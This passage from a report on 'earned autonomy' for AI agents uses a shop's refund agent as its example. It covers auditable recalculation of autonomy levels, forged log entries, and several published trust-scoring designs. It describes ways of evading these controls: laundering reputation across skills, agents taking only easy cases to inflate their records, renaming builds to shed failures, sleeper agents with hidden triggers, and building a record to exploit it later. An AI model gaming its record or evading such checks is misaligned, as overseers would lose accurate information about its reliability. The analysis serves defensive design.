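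America's standards agency, NIST, reaffirmed its confidence in the newer standards on 3 December. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that the agency also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards but gave no dates. An executive order from June already requires quantum-resistant signatures on the most important federal systems by the end of 2031. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its advice to finish the highest-priority changes by 1 January 2031 (NCSC, 2026).

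The shop needs crypto agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes as the ability to replace an algorithm while the system keeps running securely. Each record should name the scheme that signed it, and the store should be able to accept a new scheme without being rebuilt. The review panel also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. The shop could sign each checkpoint with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, and Anthropic's attack does not affect it. If the shop requires both signatures, a forger would have to break both schemes.

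## Recalculating an autonomy level so that others can check it

When an adjudicator settles a dispute or the shop finds a wrong entry, the shop must rerun its autonomy rule. If it then announces that the refund agent is at 96% and may pay refunds alone, a rival vendor or an auditor may doubt the figure. Recalibration is *auditable* if an outsider with the same log, the same version of the rule and the same date can repeat the calculation and get the same level. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability in terms of the agent's own decisions and actions, which authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify. They need to be able to do the same for the shop's decisions about the agent.

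In symbols, the agent's new level is

$$L_t = R_v(D_C,\ t,\ L_{t-1})$$

where *R*ᵥ is version *v* of the rule, *D*_C is the set of records in the log at checkpoint *C*, *t* is the date and *L*ₜ₋₁ is the level the agent held before. The date matters if, for instance, the rule ignores refunds less than 14 days old. The shop's simple rule doesn't need the previous level, but many rules do. In AWS's scheme, an agent with a score of 93 stays in the Trusted tier if it is on its way up and in the Autonomous tier if it is on its way down. An outsider who had only the current score could not tell which tier was right.

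### From the log to the gateway

The shop could run each recalculation like this:

1. It fixes the inputs by taking a checkpoint and confirming that the log only adds to the previous one. A report that arrives during the calculation waits for the next run.
2. It validates each record, checking the source, the action number, the matching payment and any open dispute. It publishes a list of the records it rejects and why, because a shop that could quietly drop records could choose its own score.
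3. It applies the rule, which it has published as a program. The program's hash identifies the version.
4. It signs a statement of the result that names the agent and build, the level, the checkpoint, the rule's hash, the date and an expiry date.
5. The gateway accepts a level only from a statement with a valid signature.
6. The log stores the statement with the reason for the run, such as a correction or a new version of the rule, and the name of whoever approved a promotion.

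Most of a success record can fail validation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) applied four checks to tasks that two benchmarks had scored as passes. They looked for passes with no traceable work behind them, false claims of completion and results that changed when the agent repeated the task. Only 19 of 84 passes on one benchmark and 76 of 180 on the other cleared all four checks. They kept the original scores beside the verdicts, so a reader can see which passes did not clear the checks.

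An outsider then repeats the shop's work. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes this procedure for a related problem, checking whether a marketplace or consortium applied its own admission rules. Anyone can download the data, compare it with a published Merkle root and run a short program that tests five conditions. Kroehl argues that if only one party can check whether the conditions hold, that party becomes the new authority, however objective the conditions look. Kroehl's company runs the system, which had only dozens of registered agents.

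### Why two honest calculations can differ

Small gaps in a rule can lead two people to different answers from the same log. If two reports have the same timestamp, the rule must specify which one counts as older, which it can do by using the log's own numbering. Otherwise, the window of 50 could start in two places.

Rounding can also change the result. On most computers, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them in reverse gives 0.6. A weighted score close to a threshold can therefore fall on either side of it, depending on the order of addition. To check whether more than 95% of refunds were correct without using fractions, the shop can test whether 20 times the number of correct refunds exceeds 19 times the total. With 48 of 50 correct, 960 exceeds 950 and the agent qualifies.

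An AI judge may return a different verdict if asked again, so the calculation should use the verdict logged at the time. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which proposes insurance-style limits on what agents do, requires repeated runs to match bit for bit. It also makes the version of its risk estimator a declared input, so an upgrade is visible as a different run.

Exact repetition is feasible. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports a test that reconstructed 7,500 executed actions from a log, and every one matched the original. Khan and Kumar K S replayed a log of 42,398 events twice and got identical results. When they changed one entry in the middle, their check detected it. But as *Proof of Execution* (2026) points out, a successful replay shows only that a result is consistent with the recorded inputs. If the desk lied about three parcels, everyone who repeats the shop's calculation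 will get the same incorrect figure of 96%.

### Changing the result and leaving the log alone

Besides editing the saved score, someone could promote the agent by lowering the threshold in a settings file from 95% to 85%, or by changing the gateway's own entry from "ask the manager" to "may pay". None of these changes touches the agent's records, so the log would still pass every check.

The AWS design has several such places. A database holds each agent's current tier, and the enforcement components read it at every call. The thresholds are configuration settings. Promotion out of the lowest tier removes a policy that forbids writing and applies broader permissions, so an administrator can produce the same result without any score by editing those policies.

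A change to the rule can also be hard to notice. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual submission to the IETF, describes scores that decay while an agent is idle. An operator who sets a very slow decay rate inflates the scores of all idle agents at once. The draft therefore requires a log entry for every such change and a new score for every agent it affects.

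The shop can protect the rule by storing each version in the log with two people's signatures and a future effective date. Kroehl proposes waiting 31 days after the thresholds are published, during which qualified participants can veto them. Neither the database administrators nor the agent's vendor should hold the key that signs results. Whoever controls the gateway's software can still ignore the signed level, but the auditor can catch this afterwards by comparing the payment company's list of refunds with the manager's approvals. Every refund without an approval should fall in a period when a valid statement allowed it.

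An old promotion keeps its valid signature after the agent has lost the level, so someone could present it to the gateway again. To prevent this, each statement can carry a number that goes up with every change, and the gateway can refuse any number lower than the latest. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* extends the idea to actions already in a queue. In its example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under version 41 of its authority. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and moves the version to 42, so the gateway rejects the order and requires a new authorisation. The paper tests this with a simulated broker. For the shop, this means checking the agent's level at the moment of payment, not when the agent makes the request.

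### Four published designs

| Design | What raises a level | What lowers it | What its makers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Trust | Five scores, then a person's signed approval | A recommendation, automatic only in mild cases | No tests reported |
| Agentic Company OS | A person's decision | A person, or a fixed program after a severe decline | Nothing yet |
| Soei | Set evidence for each level | Automatic, when a measure passes its limit | The log and replay, but not the levels |
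| TRAP | Three readings in a row above a line | One sharp drop | The whole rule, in simulation |

**Progressive Trust** treats the signed event log as authoritative and the saved score as a copy that the system must be able to rebuild from the log alone. It scores an agent on how well it judges its own confidence, when it asks for help, whether it finishes its tasks, how rarely it has to reverse its decisions, and how it responds to a refusal. The system may recommend a promotion only if all five scores clear their thresholds, each rests on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and no strongly negative event has occurred in the past 30 days.

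An outsider still couldn't always recompute those scores, because the draft doesn't fix the formula for decay. It requires only that an idle agent's score lose at least half its distance from the baseline of 0.5 over a set number of days. In Sato's worked example, a score of 0.87 with a 30-day half-life falls to 0.685 after 45 idle days. Ordinary exponential decay would give

$$0.5 + 0.37 \times 0.5^{45/30} \approx 0.63$$

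Both figures satisfy the draft. If an operator's threshold for reducing authority were 0.65, only one of the calculations would trigger a review. An operator that adopted the draft would have to publish its exact formula.

In the Agentic Company OS, each of an agent's skills has one of four levels: *shadow*, where it only drafts; *assist*, where a person approves each draft; *autonomous-sampled*, where a person spot-checks its work; and *full*. The levels are stored in a text file that language-model agents cannot change, and each change is a signed commit, which permanently records who edited the file and how. Before an action, a program checks the level in a fixed, verified version of the file, so an unapproved edit has no effect. Larsen and Moghaddam note that an attacker could still bypass the check on edits, or plant text in outside material that the system compiles into its shared files.

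Their design lets others audit the history of each level, but not the reasons for it. Apart from the automatic reduction after a severe decline, they don't specify how outcomes should change a level. An outsider can confirm that a manager promoted the refund skill on 3 June, but has no rule for checking whether the skill's record justified the promotion.

**Soei** specifies the required evidence in the most detail. Its lowest level, at which an agent only suggests code, requires none. An agent may hand back edits without approval at each step only if every claim of completion is verified or flagged. It may run several sessions that build on each other only if at least 95% of its completed items have passed verification on a reference set of tasks. To merge and deploy code unattended, it also needs signed evidence of where each file came from, and it loses this level automatically if its results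 get worse.

In the real sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, 42% of items were verified, far below the 95% target. Their prototype also records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. They list this as the first thing to fix.

### TRAP's fast demotions and slow declines

TRAP is the scoring rule from *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. Of the four designs, it has the most thorough test of how agents move between levels. It divides a readiness score into six levels, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. An agent rises one level after three readings in a row at least 0.05 above its current level's upper boundary. If its score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings, it falls immediately to the level its score supports.

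The researchers ran the rule on 100 simulated histories of 100 intervals each, in which the agent got worse at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. They compared it with a symmetric rule that needs three readings in a row to move the level in either direction. When the decline was sudden, TRAP cut the agent's authority in the same interval, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. On average, TRAP first raised the level again 10.72 intervals after recovery began, compared with 17.14 for the symmetric rule. However, an average of 55.5% of TRAP's increases after that point came while the agent's trust value was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule.

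In November 2026 the researchers reported a test in which they spread the same decline over several intervals. They counted how many of the 20 intervals of poor performance the agent spent with more authority than its score supported.

| How the decline arrived | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.81 | 9.79 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 |
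| Over 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 |

TRAP did badly in the slow declines because only a sharp drop can lower a level. Suppose an agent's readings are 0.66, 0.57, 0.48, 0.39 and 0.30. Its score now supports only level 1, but it keeps level 4 because no single drop exceeded 0.10. The researchers suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, but they have not tested it. The shop's rule already works that way because it compares the score with 95% rather than with the previous day's score.

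TRAP also shows why an auditor needs the previous level. In the researchers' tests, two agents with identical current readings could be three levels apart because of their histories. The data were artificial and involved no AI agent, so the results describe the rule's logic, not how often real agents decline slowly.

### Slower promotions, and levels that expire

Progressive Trust, the Agentic Company OS and the Digital Apprentice all require a person to approve a promotion. The approver can ask about things that no log contains, such as why the agent improved suddenly. The signature should cover the checkpoint and the rule's hash, so nobody can reuse it for another promotion. Weber and Taneja also require a new authorisation after each demotion, even if the agent's figures have recovered. None of this helps much if the approver signs whatever the system recommends. At the shop, the approver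 should at least see the list of rejected records and should not work for the vendor.

Limiting how fast an agent can be promoted gives the other checks time to work. Sato's draft raises an agent one level at a time, and *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, requires good results on every measure for a minimum period. The shop could wait seven days between a qualifying score and the promotion. If the desk compared its receipts with the log once a week, it would then find altered reports before the agent paid anything on its own. An agent that deserved promotion would get it a week later, and the manager would check 70 more refunds.

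Levels should also expire. Otherwise, someone who wants to preserve an undeserved promotion only has to stop the next recalculation. If the shop recalculates every night and each signed statement lasts 48 hours, one failed run does no harm, but after a second consecutive failure the gateway sends refunds to the manager. Decay alone doesn't have this effect. The agent in Sato's example keeps the highest level after 45 idle days because its scores, though lower, never cross the threshold for a reduction.

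Missing evidence should lead to less autonomy, as happens when the shop's log fails a check. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent drops one tier if its operator makes no commitment that others can reproduce the agent's behaviour.

### Forged failures

Measures that lower autonomy quickly can help an attacker who wants an honest agent demoted. One to three forged failures are enough to demote the shop's agent, as are one to three disputed successes. An attacker could also demote every agent in the shop without forging anything, by blocking the nightly calculation for two days.

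An attacker may be able to lower an agent's trust without access to the record. In the AWS design, a filter checks each tool call for known injection phrases, and one match blocks the call and reduces the agent's trust. If the refund agent copies a customer's message containing one of those phrases into a support ticket, it could lose trust even if it ignored the injected instruction.

Whether to demote an agent before confirming a failure depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the reported failures are genuine, *c* the daily cost of the manager's time, and ℓ the daily loss the manager would prevent if the agent really had got worse. Immediate demotion is worthwhile if

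$$p > \frac{c}{\ell}$$

If the manager's time costs £10 a day and would prevent £20 of losses (ℓ), the shop should demote the agent at once only if the reports are more likely true than false. If the refunds were £4,000 each instead of £40, ℓ would be £2,000, and a 0.5% chance that the reports are true would be enough to justify demoting the agent at once.

The published designs differ in how quickly they demote an agent. AWS does it immediately. Weber and Taneja act on the rate of corrections over a window, so one bad report doesn't usually change the level. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, a pattern of human overrides starts a review that may end in demotion. Sato lets operators automate only the least urgent reductions and always requires a person's approval for the most serious events. Requiring approval protects against forged reports of disasters, but an agent that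 really has broken a policy keeps its level until someone responds.

For refunds, the shop can demote the agent immediately and check the failures with a second source within a day. If the failure records prove to be forged, the shop marks them as invalid, runs the rule again without them and restores the agent's level with the manager's approval. The agent shouldn't have to earn back a level it lost because of forged records. Otherwise, under AWS's requirement of a high score for an entire window, one false demotion could keep the agent at the lower tier for at least 50 more actions, or five days at the shop's pace.

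### Correcting the refund agent's record

In the shop example, the agent got 45 of 50 refunds right, and the desk still protects its reports with a key that the store shares. On Saturday, Sunday and Monday, before each nightly checkpoint, an administrator uses the store's copy of the key to replace that day's report of an empty parcel with a report of the right goods. Monday night's calculation therefore gives 48 correct refunds out of 50, the manager approves the promotion, and the gateway receives a signed statement. The auditor repeats the calculation and also gets 96%, because the log contains only the altered versions of those three reports.

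On Tuesday and Wednesday the agent pays 20 refunds alone. Two more failures from earlier refunds come in, but two older failures leave the window, so the score stays at 96%. On Wednesday evening the desk compares its receipts with the log and finds three that don't match. The store signed those receipts, so the shop has good evidence of what the desk originally reported.

The manager immediately withdraws the agent's right to pay alone, and the gateway rejects any payments still waiting under the old statement. The shop adds three corrections to the log, leaving the altered entries visible, and reruns the same version of the rule for both dates.

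| Calculation | Correct refunds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, original run | 48 of 50 (96%) | Agent pays alone |
| Monday, with corrections | 45 of 50 (90%) | Manager approves |
| Wednesday, with corrections | 45 of 50 (90%) | Manager approves |

Monday's corrected result shows that the agent never qualified, and Wednesday's result determines what it may do now. The shop signs both results and records the reason. It also switches the desk to digital signatures and compares the desk's other receipts in case the administrator altered more records.

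Next, the manager reviews the 20 refunds. At the agent's usual error rate, about two will be wrong, at a cost of £80, and the chance that all 20 are right is only 12%. Most of the parcels are still in the post, so the desk opens them first when they arrive. AWS stores the state of a system before each action so that operators can reverse mistakes, but money that has reached a customer's card is harder to recover. The manager can stop any payment that hasn't gone through and ask for the rest back. The results of all 20 refunds go into the agent's record as usual, because the agent made them.

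The five failures stay on the agent's record, no matter who altered the reports. Because they are spread evenly through the window, the agent can get back to 48 after 25 more refunds at the earliest, and only if all 25 are correct. At 90% accuracy, the chance of that is about 7%.

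## Whether a true record of success justifies more autonomy

Suppose the shop's records are in order and the refund agent gets 48 of its last 50 refunds right. The argument for letting it pay alone has five premises:

1. The records are true.
2. The records are complete.
3. They concern tasks like the next one.
4. The agent has not changed.
5. It behaves the same when more is at stake.

If all five conditions hold, the shop can expect the next 50 refunds to go about as well as the last 50, allowing for chance. Signed reports, outside checkpoints and the payment company's list can support the first two conditions, so this section assumes they hold. The other three concern refunds the agent hasn't made yet, so even a perfect log can't establish them.

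### Success at one task, trust on another

*Reputation laundering* means using success on one kind of task to gain trust on another that the agent hasn't shown it can do. An agent at the shop could do this easily if the autonomy rule counted order lookups along with refunds. With 1,000 correct lookups and 50 wrong refunds, it would score 95.2% and could start paying refunds on its own.

A separate score for each skill prevents this but leaves little evidence for each score. A designer may therefore let evidence about one skill count toward the scores for related skills. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) works out when this sharing helps and how an attacker could exploit it.

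Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld, a test in which agents do tasks in simulated apps, such as those for phone calls, notes and payments, and a program checks the outcome. The 14 agents combined four designs with four models that are now old, including GPT-4o. Each agent had attempted the same 168 tasks, and Xia and Wang treated each task's main app as the skill it required.

The best agent differed from app to app. Sending every task to the agent with the best overall record would have succeeded 48.8% of the time, and choosing the best agent for each app would have raised that to 54.2%. Xia and Wang picked the winners from the same results they used to score them, so the true gain may be smaller. On a harder set of tasks, separate scores added almost nothing.

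Their formula for an agent's trust score on skill *k* is a weighted average of its results on all skills:

$$T_k = \frac{\sum_j W_{kj}\, n_j\, o_j}{\sum_j W_{kj}\, n_j}$$

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of tasks the agent has done with skill *j*, *o*ⱼ is its average result on them, and *W*ₖⱼ is how much each one counts towards skill *k*. The weight is 1 for tasks that use skill *k*, a smaller value β for tasks that use a related skill, and 0 for unrelated tasks. Xia and Wang set β to 0.1, so ten notes tasks count as much as one phone task. In a simulation with only one result per skill, borrowing results from related skills cut the loss from choosing the wrong agent by about 40%.

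Now take an agent that has done *B* notes tasks perfectly and has never tried a phone task. Its phone score is

$$T_{\text{phone}} = \frac{\beta B \times 1 + 0}{\beta B + 0} = 1$$

Both *B* and β cancel. A single notes task gives the agent a perfect phone score, because the formula averages the available evidence without adjusting for how much there is.

Xia and Wang added such an agent to the 14 and calculated what would happen if each phone task went to the agent with the highest phone score. They measured *routing regret*, the gap between the true ability of the chosen agent and that of the best one available. Regret rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1, because the phone tasks went to an agent that could not do them.

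The attack also distorted the test an operator might use to decide whether separate scores were worth using. On clean data for these two skills, separate scores improved the average result by 0.19. When the data included the newcomer, whose perfect results on notes had raised its overall average, the test showed a loss of 0.06 from using separate scores.

Authentication doesn't help here, because the agent really did the notes task, a program checked the result, and every signature on the record would be valid.

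### Why a limit on evidence fails and a gate works

Limiting how many notes tasks may count does not prevent the attack, because *B* cancels and one task has the same effect as 24. Lowering β fails for the same reason, unless it is set to zero. Xia and Wang also tried estimating from the data how closely two skills are related, but this didn't help because honest agents that were good at notes also tended to be good with phones (the correlation was 0.86). A detector identified every attacker without a false alarm, but it only flagged them, and the phone tasks still went to the wrong agent.

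Refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no results of its own on the skill in question brought regret back to 0.

An attacker can get past the gate by trying one phone task and failing it. The agent then has a phone record, so borrowing resumes, but the failure stays in the average. With *m* failures the score becomes

$$T_{\text{phone}} = \frac{\beta B}{\beta B + m}$$

and the number of notes tasks matters again. In Xia and Wang's data, an attacker with one failure needed 64 notes tasks to win the phone work. With two or more failures, 64 were not enough, and they tested no higher number.

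Laundering a score could take much less work at the shop. If the rule borrowed from order lookups with β at 0.1, an agent with one failed refund would need 191 correct lookups to exceed 95%, and it could do those in minutes. The shop is better off not borrowing at all, because its agent makes 50 refunds in five days and direct evidence arrives quickly. Borrowing makes more sense for rare tasks, where an organisation might otherwise wait a year for a usable record, but a laundered score would also take longest to expose on those tasks.

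### Easy cases within one skill

A separate record for refunds still treats all refunds alike. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, even if no one can alter the ledger of results.

Suppose 80% of the shop's refunds are routine and the agent gets 98% of those right. The rest are hard, perhaps because the customer returned only part of an order, and it gets 58% of those right. Overall it is right 90% of the time and has about an 11% chance of qualifying over any 50 refunds. If it passes every hard case to the manager, its record contains only routine refunds and its chance of qualifying rises to 92%.

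The shop may want the agent to leave hard cases to someone else, but it would be a mistake to let a record of routine refunds earn the agent permission to handle hard ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes replacing the single score with a set of signed credentials, each for a specific kind of work. The shop could similarly give the agent more autonomy for routine refunds only. Someone other than the agent would need to decide which refunds are routine, because an agent with permission to pay routine refunds could otherwise relabel a hard case as routine.

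### When the agent changes

AWS observes that an agent can be accurate one day and make things up the next, after a change to its prompt or model. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracked how open-source chat models scored on trust benchmarks across eight release changes. It concludes that nobody should presume a score carries over to a later release without measuring again. It defines a release as materially new if the developer has changed the model's weights, size, instruction training, way of splitting text into units or template for formatting conversations.

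The shop may not know that any of this has happened, because a vendor can replace the model behind a product without renaming it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a version change should cancel earlier evidence and require a new validation. For that to work, the shop needs a contract requiring the vendor to announce changes, or planted cases that would reveal them.

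Cancelling the whole record after every update is safe, but each new build then has to earn autonomy again. It would need five days to make 50 refunds and another five for the last parcels to arrive, and the manager would approve about 100 refunds in those ten days. If the vendor updated the agent every two weeks, the agent would work alone for at most four days in 14. The vendor would also have a reason to put off updates, including security fixes.

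The shop could instead carry the old record over at a discount, but Xia and Wang's cancellation applies here too. If the old build got 48 of 50 right and the new build has no results, the new build's score is 96% at any discount, because there is nothing else to average. The discount matters only once the new build has results of its own. Suppose it gets eight of its first ten refunds right. Its score is then 93.3% if the old record keeps its full weight and 85.3% if the old record is cut to a tenth of its weight. The shop therefore needs the same gate, and a new build should not inherit anything until it has made some refunds under supervision.

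Tests before release can shorten the wait. AWS tests every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions on cases with known answers, and one unauthorised tool call in the adversarial cases blocks the release. Khan and Kumar K S propose rerunning a fixed set of reference tasks and automatically demoting an agent if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. The shop could test the new build on several hundred old refund requests whose parcels the desk has already opened. This would show whether the build had become worse at familiar cases, but not how it would handle a new kind of fraud.

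An agent's score can fall even if the agent hasn't changed. Weber and Taneja distinguish an agent that has got worse from a professional who has changed their own methods and from a change in the standards for judging the work. For example, if the returns desk starts rejecting scuffed boxes, accepting one is no longer correct, though it was last month. When the standard changes like this, Weber and Taneja would recalculate the old scores under the new standard before comparing them with later ones.

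A record follows an agent's name, so an agent can keep a good record after it changes, or lose a bad one by taking a new name without changing. A vendor might rename build 7 as build 8 to get rid of its failures. The vendor would gain little under the shop's rolling window, because the old failures would leave it within 50 refunds anyway. If the rule counted every refund ever made, the new name would erase the failures for good. In Xia and Wang's study, an attacker dropped a bad history, returned under a new identity, and won the phone work with only eight notes tasks.

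### When more is at stake

Promotion removes a check that was in place while the agent earned its record. Before promotion, the manager approves each refund, so the record covers only refunds that the manager let through. Suppose the agent proposed 52 refunds, four of them wrong. The manager stopped two of the wrong ones, and the other two were paid and counted as failures. The record then shows 48 successes out of 50, or 96%. But the agent was right on only 48 of 52 proposals, or 92.3%, and after promotion nobody will stop errors like the two the manager caught. The shop can avoid overstating the agent's accuracy by counting rejected proposals as failures once it has confirmed that the manager was right to reject them.

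The amount at stake may also affect how the agent behaves. A party can build up a good record at the right task, with no easy cases and no false names, in order to exploit it once. Gatta and colleagues show that a better reputation can make this more tempting, because people entrust more money to an agent with a good name. Let *f* be the fee an agent earns on each pound of business per period, θ the share of that pound it could steal, and β (here a discount factor, unrelated to Xia and Wang's weight) the present value of a pound due next period. If reputations change very slowly and nobody has to post a deposit, temptation grows with reputation when

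$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the present value of all future fees from one pound of business per period. In one of the paper's settings, the agent can steal 70p of each pound or earn 6p on it per period. If a pound next period is worth 90p now, the fees are worth 60p in total, so each extra pound of business adds more to the value of stealing than to the value of staying honest. If it is worth 95p, the fees are worth £1.20, and a better reputation strengthens the reason to stay honest. The model describes an operator that keeps the money, so in the shop example it fits the vendor better than the software.

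Gatta and colleagues also compared two outcomes for a party that cheats: starting again from nothing under a new identity, or carrying on under the old one with a damaged score. Having to start again generally deterred cheating more, since a damaged reputation still brings in some business. The shop's rule is very lenient by this standard. An agent with 50 correct refunds that diverts one payment to its vendor drops to 49 of 50, or 98%, and keeps its autonomy. The shop should treat proven theft as grounds for wiping the record, however high the percentage.

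The software itself may also behave well in routine work and then turn malicious when a particular trigger appears. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) study such *sleeper agents* in *DynaTrust*. Their system raises an agent's trust score slowly, lowers it sharply, and disconnects the agent from the others if the score drops below about 0.3. They tested it on groups of agents that wrote programs together, with some agents set to inject harmful instructions on cue. The system blocked more than 86% of the attacks that the models had not already refused.

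A sleeper agent's history contains no warning before its first attack, and every agent in DynaTrust starts with a perfect score. Another part of the system, which checks each instruction as one agent sends it to another, can catch the first attack. The falling score mainly limits what the agent can do afterwards. DynaTrust then replaces the agent with a copy that has the same role but none of its memory. This would help if someone had planted false memories, but the copy would still have the trigger if it were part of the model itself.

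### The dispute over scores

Supporters of earned autonomy argue that a fixed choice of full or read-only access ignores how the agent performs, and that a permanent approval queue tires its reviewers. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends that people intervene less often as a system proves reliable, and that a person approve and document each increase in autonomy.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that constant checking hurts performance. In its team games, the model that never came to trust its partners lost every scenario that involved adversity, and 99% of its deaths came from a penalty for indecision. That penalty was part of the game's design, though, and a refund that waits an hour for the manager does the shop very little harm.

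Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, objects that no overall measure of performance should authorise a risky action. Each action should need its own current evidence. For example, an agent preparing a medication order must have an up-to-date list of the patient's medicines. If the list is old, the order waits, however well the agent has done before. Zabolotnii's rule permits an action only if every mandatory check passes, and a check with an unknown result counts as failed. The rival rule adds up warning signs, each 0 or 1 in the main experiment, and permits the action if

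$$\sum_i w_i m_i < \tau$$

where *m*ᵢ is a warning sign, *w*ᵢ its weight and τ the limit.

This score covers only the current action, not the agent's past results, so Zabolotnii's experiments do not test earned autonomy directly. The objection still applies to any rule that lets a good record make up for missing evidence. Suppose the shop gave the agent's record a weight of 0.7 and proof of the return a weight of 0.3, and approved a refund whenever the total reached 0.65. An agent with a perfect record could then pay refunds with no proof that the customer had sent anything back.

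The main experiment used 174 invented file changes by a programming agent. Half were harmless, and half contained a planted fault, such as a password in the code or a test the agent had switched off. The correct response was to block 63 of the 87 faulty changes and send the other 24 to a person. Zabolotnii took one set of weights and a limit from a vendor's published example, then searched for the settings that worked best.

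| Rule | Admitted, should block (of 63) | Admitted, needed review (of 24) | Harmless changes refused (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score, vendor's example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, best settings | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Permissions only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The zeros in the first row make the method look better than it is, because they come from a second run on the same cases. On the first run, the checks missed seven of the 24 changes that needed review, and Zabolotnii improved them before running them again.

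With the best settings, the score made the same decision as the separate checks in every case. Zabolotnii proves when this happens for warning signs that are either on or off and that each appear alone in some case. The two rules always agree if and only if the limit, τ, is no higher than the smallest weight. One warning sign is then enough to refuse an action, and nothing can offset it. The vendor's example had weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a limit of 0.6, so no single sign could stop an action. The fault was in letting the signs offset one another, which a score can be set up to avoid.

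Both rules did worse on a second test, for which an AI model from another company wrote 124 new cases after reading the policy but without seeing the checks. The checks admitted 35 of 79 faulty changes, and so did the best score, since neither rule can act on a fault that no check detects. After excluding flaws in the test and faults that the checks were never meant to catch, the checks still missed 16 of 62, including passwords hidden in connection addresses and a disguised file path.

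In another test, on approvals for merging code, Zabolotnii's full system made the right decision on all 72 attempts, but so did a separately written program with the same policy and the same memory of earlier events. All the cases were artificial, and nobody has measured how much the refusals would hinder real work.

### What supporters can answer

A supporter can accept the checks and still want the record. The checks determine whether an action may go ahead, but someone must still decide which of the actions that pass also need a person's approval, and the record is relevant to that decision. A record of outcomes can also reveal faults that nobody thought to check for. For example, the returns desk will eventually find an empty parcel even if nobody wrote a test for it. AWS's design already uses both the checks and the record, since its safety floor applies whatever the overall score.

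Setting a separate autonomy level for each skill, as in the designs of Larsen and Moghaddam and of Weber and Taneja, partly answers the objection about relevance, but only if each skill is narrow enough. "Refunds" was too broad for the agent that passed its hard cases to the manager. However, dividing skills more narrowly leaves fewer results for each one.

For actions that are hard or impossible to undo, the usual answer is a fixed ceiling on autonomy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes granting permission in high-stakes fields only when a task needs it and only while the task lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate. AWS's top tier has no such ceiling, which makes it harder to defend.

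The shop can work out roughly where its ceiling belongs. Suppose the manager's time costs £1 per refund and the manager catches half of the wrong ones. Checking a refund of value *x* saves money if the agent's error rate is above

$$p = \frac{1}{0.5\,x}$$

For a £40 refund that is 5%, which matches the shop's 95% threshold. For larger refunds the agent has to be much more reliable, and it takes a longer record to show that it is:

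| Refund | Highest acceptable error rate | Refunds in a row without an error, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| £40 | 5% | 59 |
| £400 | 0.5% | 598 |
| £4,000 | 0.05% | 5,990 |

A refund ten times as large needs a record about ten times as long. At ten refunds a day, a record of 5,990 refunds would take about 20 months to build, and each would have to be for around £4,000 and made by an agent that had not changed in that time. Few shops could collect that evidence, so the manager should keep approving the largest refunds personally, however well the agent handles the small ones.
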